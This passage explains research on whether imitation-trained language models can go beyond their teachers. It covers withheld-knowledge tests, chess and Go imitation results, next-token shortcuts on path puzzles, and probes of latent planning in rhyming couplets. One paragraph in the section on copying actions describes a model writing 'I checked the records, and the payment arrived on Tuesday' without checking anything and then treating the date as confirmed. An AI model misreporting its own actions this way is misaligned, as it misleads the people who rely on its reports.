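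Because waiting a century for the answer is impractical, Byrnes proposes a shorter test using linear algebra, the study of grids of numbers, called matrices, and how they transform lists of numbers, called vectors. Developers would train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. They would then see whether the model could answer tricky questions that go beyond the books and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not, because a typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept with another. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix, a row operation or an eigenvector is can't understand a sentence that relates all three.

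He points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests that models are much better at using concepts from that data than at forming new ones. He also cites researchers who say that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is really new. This evidence is suggestive at best, since companies would want more data anyway, and the mathematics of 2026 has quickly outdated reports of what models can't do.

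### Notes, stored activations and fresh eyes

The most detailed reply came from a reader who agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought larger ones might pass it. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, but a chain of thought lifts this limit. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million steps in sequence, enough to work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and build on it later.

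The reader also argued that stored activations can act like updated weights. As a transformer processes a token, each layer saves some numbers that the same layer can read when it processes later tokens. After a good explanation, the numbers saved at its final period might hold a rich representation of the new concept. For the next forward pass, it makes little difference whether the concept is in the weights or in these saved numbers.

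Byrnes answers that the model comes to the notes with "fresh eyes" on each forward pass, because its weights haven't changed. The notes are just a few more pages of textbook, and the books in the context presumably already contain good explanations. If the model can't understand eigenvectors from any textbook within one pass, it can't understand its own notes about them either. Similarly, he argues, a student's notes wouldn't save her much time if she could send them back to herself before she had studied the subject.

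Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can return to an earlier layer only through the tokens the model writes. Suppose the network needs 10 layers to form each new concept from the one before. The idea of a matrix is ready at layer 10, matrix multiplication at layer 20, and so on. Later tokens can reuse these stored activations, but only at higher layers, so a network with 100 layers can build at most ten concepts on top of one another, however much text it reads. Writing a token returns information to the first layer, but with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits.

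The disagreement is therefore about how much understanding the model can compress into text that its lowest layers can use. The reader suggested that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, try several of them, and notice when one hasn't worked. Byrnes doubts that any text could convey enough understanding of a subject like linear algebra, whose concepts build on one another.

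A model can at least partly get around the problem by writing out each step. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1) gives (2·1 + 1·1, 1·1 + 2·1) = (3, 3), which is three times the original vector. So (1, 1) is an eigenvector, a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. A model that had never seen linear algebra could check this with school arithmetic. Byrnes grants that a model can in principle carry out any computation by writing out steps, but he compares it to following a program without understanding what the program does. This seems a fair description of checking an example. Developing the subject is harder because it requires some sense of which steps are promising, and working that out from definitions every time is slow. It isn't obviously impossible, though, especially for a system that can write millions of tokens.

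Another reader worried that the same argument, made ten years ago, would have ruled out today's models, which can do tasks in an unfamiliar code base that take a programmer eight hours. Byrnes replied that a model doesn't need to learn much to do these tasks when it has read more code than a person could in a century of nonstop reading. A person with that background could mostly recombine what they already knew. He may be right, but this makes his view harder to test, because any success can count as recombination unless someone has first removed the relevant knowledge from the training text.

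Several readers thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for a weakness of transformers. They have a point, since a frozen transformer has the same number of layers whether it learned from human text or from rewards. A network that carries a running internal state from step to step could in principle learn an update rule by imitation. One reader reported a toy example in which such a network imitated a standard method of choosing among gambles with unknown payoffs. After training on runs of 50 steps, it kept learning successfully up to the 100th step. Byrnes accepts that this is possible in principle but believes it would be hopelessly inefficient at a useful scale.

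Developers can also update the weights while the model is in use, for instance by training the model on its own best notes. Byrnes would then credit the improvement to the program that selects the notes and runs the training, not to imitation. This is consistent with his definitions, but it narrows the practical meaning of his conclusion, because the ceiling applies only to a model whose weights never change.

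### Tests with withheld knowledge

When Byrnes proposed the linear algebra test, he said nobody had run it. Telling a current model to forget the subject wouldn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that a modern model told to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably lose its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question. Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

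The largest of these is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and training a second model of the same design on modern web pages. One purpose of such models is to see whether they can make discoveries that came after their training text was written. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

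The closest experiment to Byrnes's test used Python, a programming language from 1991. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of Python functions, then asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation. The scores of the pre-1931 models rose slowly as the models got bigger. Models trained on the web did far better, but their training data included a great deal of code.

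This is what Byrnes would expect, but it's weak evidence for his view, because these models aren't very capable at anything. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares several models on ARC, a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren. The paper's model, TypewriterLM, learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, learned from text that mostly predates 1900, and Qwen3-4B is a small modern model. Random guessing would score about 25%.

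| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Easier ARC questions | Harder ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does little better than chance on school science could not have discovered relativity. Its poor performance is partly due to the quality of its training text. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

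Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Talkie can produce information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents had wrong dates or modern introductions. Luo and colleagues took more care, removing library stamps and editors' notes. When they trained TypewriterLM to follow instructions, they limited its sample answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common function words. They then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The probabilities were lower for events after the cutoff, while a modern model's changed little over time. So the cutoff mostly works, but the result also shows how far these models are from forecasting the news, which a perfect predictor of text would have to do.

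Hla has tried to use rewards to train GPT-1900 to make discoveries. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the model on more physics texts and then used reinforcement learning on observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher. But *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* discloses that the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900. Also, whoever designs the rewards in any such experiment already knows which explanation turned out to be right, and can pass some of that knowledge to the model through them.

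In a much smaller experiment, *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld only the concept of zero. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 on 10,000 sums such as "4+9-8+8=13", in which zero appeared only as the last digit of numbers like 10. The networks then failed on sums that involved zero as a number, such as "3-3=0", but withholding other digits in the same way caused no such failure. Training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved the results substantially. Networks that had first learned from English text, with almost all numerals and arithmetic removed, needed about half as many of these examples.

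This fits Byrnes's view quite well, since the networks acquired the concept when their weights changed, not by thinking about what they already knew. But people found zero hard too. Zeng and colleagues say it took over 2,400 years to get from a Babylonian placeholder symbol to a formal definition of zero as a number. The networks were also tiny and had to answer immediately, so the experiment doesn't test whether a large model could work out the concept by reasoning in writing.

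*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave large models something closer to the textbook test. Experts wrote 500 sets of new material, including the laws of an invented country and the manual for a made-up programming language, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In a check without the material, the success rate was below 1%, so the models did learn something from their context with their weights frozen. They did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to infer laws from data or simulate a complex environment.

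These scores are low, but Byrnes's explanation isn't the only one that fits them. Dou and colleagues trace many of the failures to models ignoring part of the material, which better training might fix, and all ten models are now at least about a year old. Most of the material is also only partly new. An invented country's laws still use familiar ideas such as contracts and precedents, whereas the linear algebra test would remove the ideas themselves.

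The same distinction applies to evidence that models can find true facts nobody gave them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. Some of the models' proposals exactly matched results that scientists had recorded only after the models' knowledge cutoff. The models found more of these results when their training set contained more facts that appeared only once.

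The explanation comes from a statistical rule. If 20% of the entries in a sample occur only once, the chance that the next entry will be new is also about 20%. A model whose probabilities match its data should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Suppose that half of this probability goes to plausible candidates, each with a 30% to 50% chance of being true. If we ignore estimation errors, the theory of Uzunoglu and colleagues guarantees that at least 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%, of the model's output will be discoveries. Their upper limit is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, because it allows for all of the new statements being plausible. In this example, the model also produces, on average, at least one false statement for each discovery.

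So a predictor can go beyond the facts in its training data, and the theory helps to explain how. But a new formula is still the same kind of thing as the formulas the predictor learned from, so these results don't settle Byrnes's claim about concepts.

A direct test may be easiest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes erasing a theorem from a trained model, along with its paraphrases and the smaller results that lead to it, then asking the model to prove the theorem from basic axioms. A proof checker would verify the proof, and the attempt wouldn't count if the model recalled a result it should have forgotten. This would be far cheaper than training a large model without linear algebra, and it could use much more capable models than talkie. The weak point is the erasing, since traces of a theorem may survive in later mathematics that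 builds on it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the erasing might have damaged the model's ability to reason about related mathematics.

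## Imitation tested in games and puzzles

Games are good tests of the limits of imitation because researchers can choose whose play a network learns from and then rate the network on the same scale as those players. Puzzles give researchers even more control, since they can generate the examples themselves and know which steps require looking ahead. Networks trained by imitation outperform everyone they learned from in some of these tests, but fail in others at tasks a child could do on paper.

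### How a chess imitator can beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three networks on chess games from the website Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. On rating scales of this type, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. Each network had 50 million weights and learned by predicting the next character in lists of moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". The networks were not given a board, the rules or anybody's rating. To rate them, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network that couldn't produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

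At a temperature of 0.001, where a network nearly always plays its most probable move, the network with a cap of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one with a cap of 1300 reached roughly 1500. A lead of 450 points corresponds to winning about 93% of games, so the network with a cap of 1000 should easily beat any player it learned from. It did not surpass those players at high temperatures, and the network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from at any temperature from 0.001 to 1.5.

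Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to judge the first network's moves in 100 games:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The gain averaged about two percentage points, but it was concentrated in relatively few positions, where it could exceed five points. This may explain why such a small average gain raised the rating so much. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders matters a lot.

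The paper proves that low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting. Suppose that k players are all equally likely to face any position, and that a network imitates them perfectly. Its move probabilities are then the average of theirs, so its expected reward R is the average of their rewards:

$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{player}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{player}_i)$$

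At a temperature of 1, the imitator performs at the average level of the players it imitates, so it can't beat the best one. At a low enough temperature, it plays the most popular move, which amounts to a vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that this beats the best player exactly when the most popular moves score higher, on average, than that player's moves.

For example, suppose that in some position 55% of players choose the best move, while 25% and 20% choose two worse ones. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities, the imitator plays the best move with probability

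$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.55^2+0.25^2+0.20^2} = \frac{0.3025}{0.405} \approx 75\%$$

In a game with five such positions, an imitator gets all five right about 5% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 23% of the time at 0.5.

Now suppose 45% of players make the same tempting mistake, 30% choose the best move and 25% choose another move. The same temperature setting lowers the imitator's chance of choosing the best move to about 25% and raises its chance of making the mistake to 57%. At a temperature of 0.1, it makes the mistake 98% of the time. Voting therefore makes shared errors more frequent, even though it averages out errors that people make in different ways.

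The theory therefore requires varied mistakes, but these can come from a single player who sometimes moves at random, because the good move in each position remains the most common choice. Zhang and colleagues think that a lack of variety also explains the failure at 1500. In positions that occurred often in the data, players' choices varied most under the cap of 1000 and least under the cap of 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same.

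This explanation is plausible, but three data sets are not much evidence for it. The measurement also mostly covers openings and endgames, because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique. None of the networks got clearly above 1500, so a small network that plays from a list of moves might also be unable to play much better than that. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions no human expert could devise.

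### Experts who know different things

In chess, the strongest players are usually better in most positions, but in other fields people know different things, and an imitator can benefit from that in other ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, and close to 20% at a temperature of 1. About 20 experts give the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong ones, so the right answer can get the most votes without a majority.

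If the other 80 share one misconception, voting fails. An imitator can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law and the doctor writes 80% of the text on medicine, an imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, even at a temperature of 1. The theorem about averages doesn't apply here because the two experts don't answer the same questions equally often. In experiments of this type, Abreu and colleagues got near-perfect accuracy by imitating experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough of them and they kept to their own subjects.

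Their hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which country a person came from, and another might know that country's capital, but no expert knew both. A model with a billion weights answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing from which words tend to occur together. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got over 60%. The model went beyond any one expert, but it did so by combining facts that were already in the training text. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

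Choosing whose play to imitate also helps in chess. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that language models tuned on the games of single grandmasters all did better than the general chess model they started from, although only in games against Stockfish's weakest level. A system that chose among these models during the game did better than one that averaged their weights.

### Learning Go from people and from self-play

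The Go program AlphaGo Zero allows a more direct comparison between imitation and search. DeepMind (2017) reported that it learned only by playing against itself, and that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A program then searches by repeatedly following a line of play from the current position, favoring moves that have a high p, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the new position, and the program updates its averages for the moves that led there. After 1,600 of these trials, the share that went through each move becomes that move's new probability, π. If p for a move was 5% but half of the trials went through it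 because the positions after it looked good, π for that move is 50%.

Training then adjusts the network so that its first impressions match the result of the search, and its estimates match the actual winner z. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The second part of AlphaGo Zero's loss has the same form as a language model's loss, but the target is the search's move probabilities instead of the next word in a text. So the network also learns by copying, but it copies a search that uses the network itself and plays better as the network improves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis would call this distillation instead of imitation, because the network learns to match the full set of probabilities and not just the chosen move.

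In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured what self-play added by training another network of the same design on human games. After three days, the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. Although the self-play network was worse at predicting experts' moves, it played much better, and beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, according to the paper's tables, though these contradict the main text. During training, the self-play program, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard corner sequences that people play, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations.

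Copying a search doesn't fully replace it, though. A larger version trained for 40 days had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. If the ratings are taken literally, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the version with search. The network alone was still about as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, so it had learned much of what the searches found.

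The closest parallel to today's language models is AlphaGo Master, which first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games and reached a rating of 4,858, so starting from imitation didn't hold it near human level. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, later beat it 89 games to 11. But Silver and colleagues had also given AlphaGo Master hand-designed features, so we can't tell whether the human games held it back.

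Go is unusually well suited to this method because a program can apply the rules exactly, simulate any line of play, and always determine who won. Training on rewards without such a search may improve play much less. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of a chess language model's moves that were legal from 38% to as much as 61%, but the model still found Stockfish's preferred move only 9–10% of the time.

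### Chess without looking ahead

If a network can learn so much from a search, it might eventually make the search unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one machine about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates from the position and the move. To play, a program uses the network to predict the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest.

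The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish under the time limit used to make the training data. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign in lost positions where programs play on, that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable, and that programs take greater advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

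They also ran a tournament that included two programs trained by self-play, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. For those two, the ratings without search come from choosing moves by the network's evaluations alone:

| Network | Learned from | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Self-play | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Self-play | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) |

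The gap is between 400 and 500 points in every row. Larger transformers consistently did better, but it isn't clear that further scaling would close the gap. In tests with smaller networks, adding layers stopped helping at around 16. A later transformer from the Leela project used a design adapted to chess to outperform networks of similar size from Ruoss and colleagues with less computation. Ruoss and colleagues think their method is unlikely to do much better than the engine it learns from. This is an important difference from AlphaGo Zero, whose teacher kept improving.

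The network that plays chess "without search" still compares every legal move by its predicted result, which is an outcome-directed search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly, without this comparison. These solved 65.7% of chess puzzles, against 83.3% for networks of the same size that predicted the value of each move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position provides only one best move to learn from but around 30 legal moves to evaluate. A network may also look ahead internally, as researchers have since found in one chess network.

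The program is weak in winning positions because it doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next. When several moves all seem certain to win, it has no reason to prefer the one that continues its previous idea, so it can switch between different ways of winning and sometimes draw. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked certain to win.

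### When a finished answer hides how to find it

Stockfish's estimates gave the chess network a useful lesson for every move. A text that shows only a finished solution can teach much less. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan demonstrate this with a puzzle in which several separate paths lead outward from one starting point. The model sees a shuffled list of connections, the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path to the goal. For example:

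- The connections are 12→26, 7→31, 4→18, 26→9, 31→4 and 7→12.
- The start is 7 and the goal is 9.
- The answer is 7, 12, 26, 9.

Working backward is easy because only 26 leads to 9, only 12 leads to 26, and only 7 leads to 12. Working forward, the solver has to choose between 31 and 12 at the first step and can't tell which is right without following the paths.

Next-token training lets a model avoid this work. During training, the model sees the correct numbers before the one it must predict, so to predict 26 it can look for the connection that starts at 12. This shortcut predicts every number except the first one after the start, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

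Once a model has learned the shortcut, only that first choice can teach it to work backward. As with learning to factor, a nearly correct method gets no credit. If each of five steps could use any of 10 simple operations, there would be 100,000 possible combinations, and one wrong operation would usually make the answer wrong.

The experiments support this. Models that fitted up to 200,000 training puzzles perfectly did no better on new ones than picking a path at random, which succeeds half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. This was true of small transformers, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different type of network. When the researchers started a model on a random path, it nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

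This differs from a more common criticism of language models, that small errors add up. With a 1% chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. A program that checks the text and backs up after errors could largely fix that problem, but it could not fix a model that never learned to choose the right path.

The networks are capable of solving the puzzle. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path from the goal back to the start, even small ones trained from scratch learned to solve it. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier correct steps during training, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once. This removed the shortcut, and models solved some of the easier puzzles, but on most puzzles they couldn't fit the training data.

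Researchers have since found several ways around the failure:

- *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept ordinary next-token training but inserted later points on the path into the training text as hints. On some longer puzzles, models then succeeded with hints they had generated themselves.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained models to predict the order in which later tokens would appear. This solved a puzzle with five paths of length five, on which predicting several tokens at once failed.
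- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state, and solved close to 100% of every type of path puzzle it tried.
- *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) used models that can fill in tokens in any order, and so can start from the goal. They came close to perfect accuracy, though some runs never found the right order.

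Plain next-token training still fails. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found the same failure on a small version with two paths, where predicting several tokens at once did work. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that a standard language model can represent a solution, and that the open question was whether next-token training could ever find it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to what next-token training finds, even with plenty of data, rather than to what the network can compute.

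It is less clear how much this matters for large language models. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but didn't test, that a model trained on novels might learn to write endings that follow from the backstory without learning to choose a backstory that sets up a good ending. Their puzzles also leave out any written reasoning before the answer. A model that had learned to list the path backward first could solve each step with a simple lookup, so training text that includes the work could remove the problem. The failure applies most clearly to text like a polished proof, which leaves out how the author found the first step. Researchers now use related puzzles, in which a model has to combine skills it already has, to study what reinforcement learning adds.

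### Copying actions without the knowledge behind them

A demonstrator may also know something that the recording leaves out. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

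In these recordings, the expert always finds a prize in the box they open. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the real chance is 50%. The prediction would be correct if the expert had chosen, since an expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is. The model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, even though it chose at random.

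The mistake becomes more serious when feedback is unreliable. Suppose that a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, A or B, each with its own drug. Doctors in the training data have seen a lab result and choose the right drug 95% of the time. The right drug helps 70% of patients and the wrong one 40%. A model that hasn't seen the lab result happens to choose drug A, and the patient doesn't improve. If the model treats its own choice like a doctor's, the odds of disease A against disease B are

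$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.6} = 9.5$$

which makes disease A about 90% likely. The correct odds leave out the first factor in each product and come to 0.3/0.6, so disease A is only 33% likely and the model should switch drugs. If it instead gives drug A again and the patient still doesn't improve, its estimate for disease A rises to 99%, when it should fall to 20%. Each failure makes the model more confident, because the evidence it wrongly takes from its own choice outweighs the bad result.

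Something similar could happen in text. People usually write "I checked the records, and the payment arrived on Tuesday" after checking the records. A model can produce the same sentence without checking anything, then continue as if the date had been confirmed.

Ortega and colleagues propose that a model should treat its own actions as interventions, learning from their effects but not from the fact that it chose them. In the example with the boxes, it would then correctly remain unsure until it saw what was inside. They show that a model following this rule tries each action in proportion to how likely it is that an informed expert would take it, and that under broad conditions the model eventually behaves like the expert. But applying the rule requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, and it may not be possible to work these out from the recordings alone. One can also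 train the model on situations its own actions produced, correcting it toward what an expert would have done there.

The problem disappears if the model can see everything the demonstrator used to decide, and it matters less if the model can infer the missing information from what it does see. In chess, both players see the whole board, so an imitator has all the facts they had, though not their thinking. A model that answers questions about a company's accounts or a patient's illness often lacks facts that the people it imitates had.

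The same error undermines attempts to pursue a goal by having an imitator fill in the action that came before the desired result. A model told that a box contained the prize still can't identify which box to open, so it names one at random and then treats its choice as correct. Likewise, a model asked what a company did before its sales doubled may name a step that worked only because the managers had information about their market that the model lacks.

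## Looking for plans inside the network

A network that ends a couplet with a good rhyme may have chosen the rhyme before it wrote the line, or it may have written most of the line and then found a word that fit. To tell these apart, researchers examine the network's activations for signs of latent planning, in which a representation of a later word shapes the text before it. If models that learned only from human text do this, then imitation can teach a network to work towards something it hasn't written yet. That still wouldn't mean the network is searching, because it could aim for one word without comparing it with alternatives.

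### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For example, they can run a model on a thousand couplets, record the activations at the end of each first line, and train the probe to predict the word that will end the second line. If the probe does well on new couplets, the activations contain information about that word.

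Single activations are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

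An intervention changes the activations while the model is running. Researchers can set a feature to zero, multiply it, or use patching, which replaces some activations with those from a run on a different text. If the output changes in the expected way, the model was using the information in those activations.

A successful probe can't show that a model plans ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's activations, because anything that identifies the sequence also determines how it continues. But the model doesn't need to plan those numbers, since it only has to add two each time. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

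An experiment in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) shows how hard probe results can be to interpret. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, wrote lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. Their activations predicted the next few guesses fairly well and distant ones much worse. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, until they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's plan becomes more stable as it writes more. But the models always wrote their most probable token, which can produce repetitive lists, and a probe would predict those because they follow a pattern, as it does with 0, 2, 4, 6. Each fit also used only 69 lists, with thousands of activations per list, which makes a close fit easier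 to get.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by cause and effect. A model that has read n tokens is planning for a word t if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make t fit.

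In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning but probably not backward planning, because a model can predict "is" without representing which city follows.

### Rabbits, habits and accountants

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. In a 2025 study on Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

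Changing the model's features at the line break showed that it plans ahead. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. When they also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model could end its line with "green". Making the same change at any other token had no effect.

The evidence for backward planning comes from the word "like". The "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons, and these helped to produce "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed both the comparison and the word "rabbit" from the output.

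The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. This figure measures forward planning better than backward planning, because it counts lines that end with the added word even if nothing earlier in the line leads up to it. After a line about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" prepare the reader for the last word. After a line about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" comes without preparation. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

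A smaller model can complete the same couplet without a plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it to Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights, which answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later word. No feature met these criteria. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the final step, where the sound of "grab it" seems to have combined with the sense of compulsion in "had to".

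Hanna and Ameisen looked for plans only one word long. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. All five were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", but only the largest did as well when the answer was "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

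The models had features for "accountant" that were active at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made the models worse at writing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much better at writing "an", even for the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when "a" was right, presumably because "a" is the default.

The researchers also argued against two simpler explanations. One is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the words often occur together. But when the researchers froze all the other features, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through intermediate features that promote the right article. The other is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word. This is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now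 there" should continue with "is 1". The smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

### Why two studies of couplets seem to disagree

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Hanna and Ameisen had a model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had each Qwen-3 model finish the couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting near rhymes such as "craze" and "page". At the end of the first line, they then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows that they were planning ahead.

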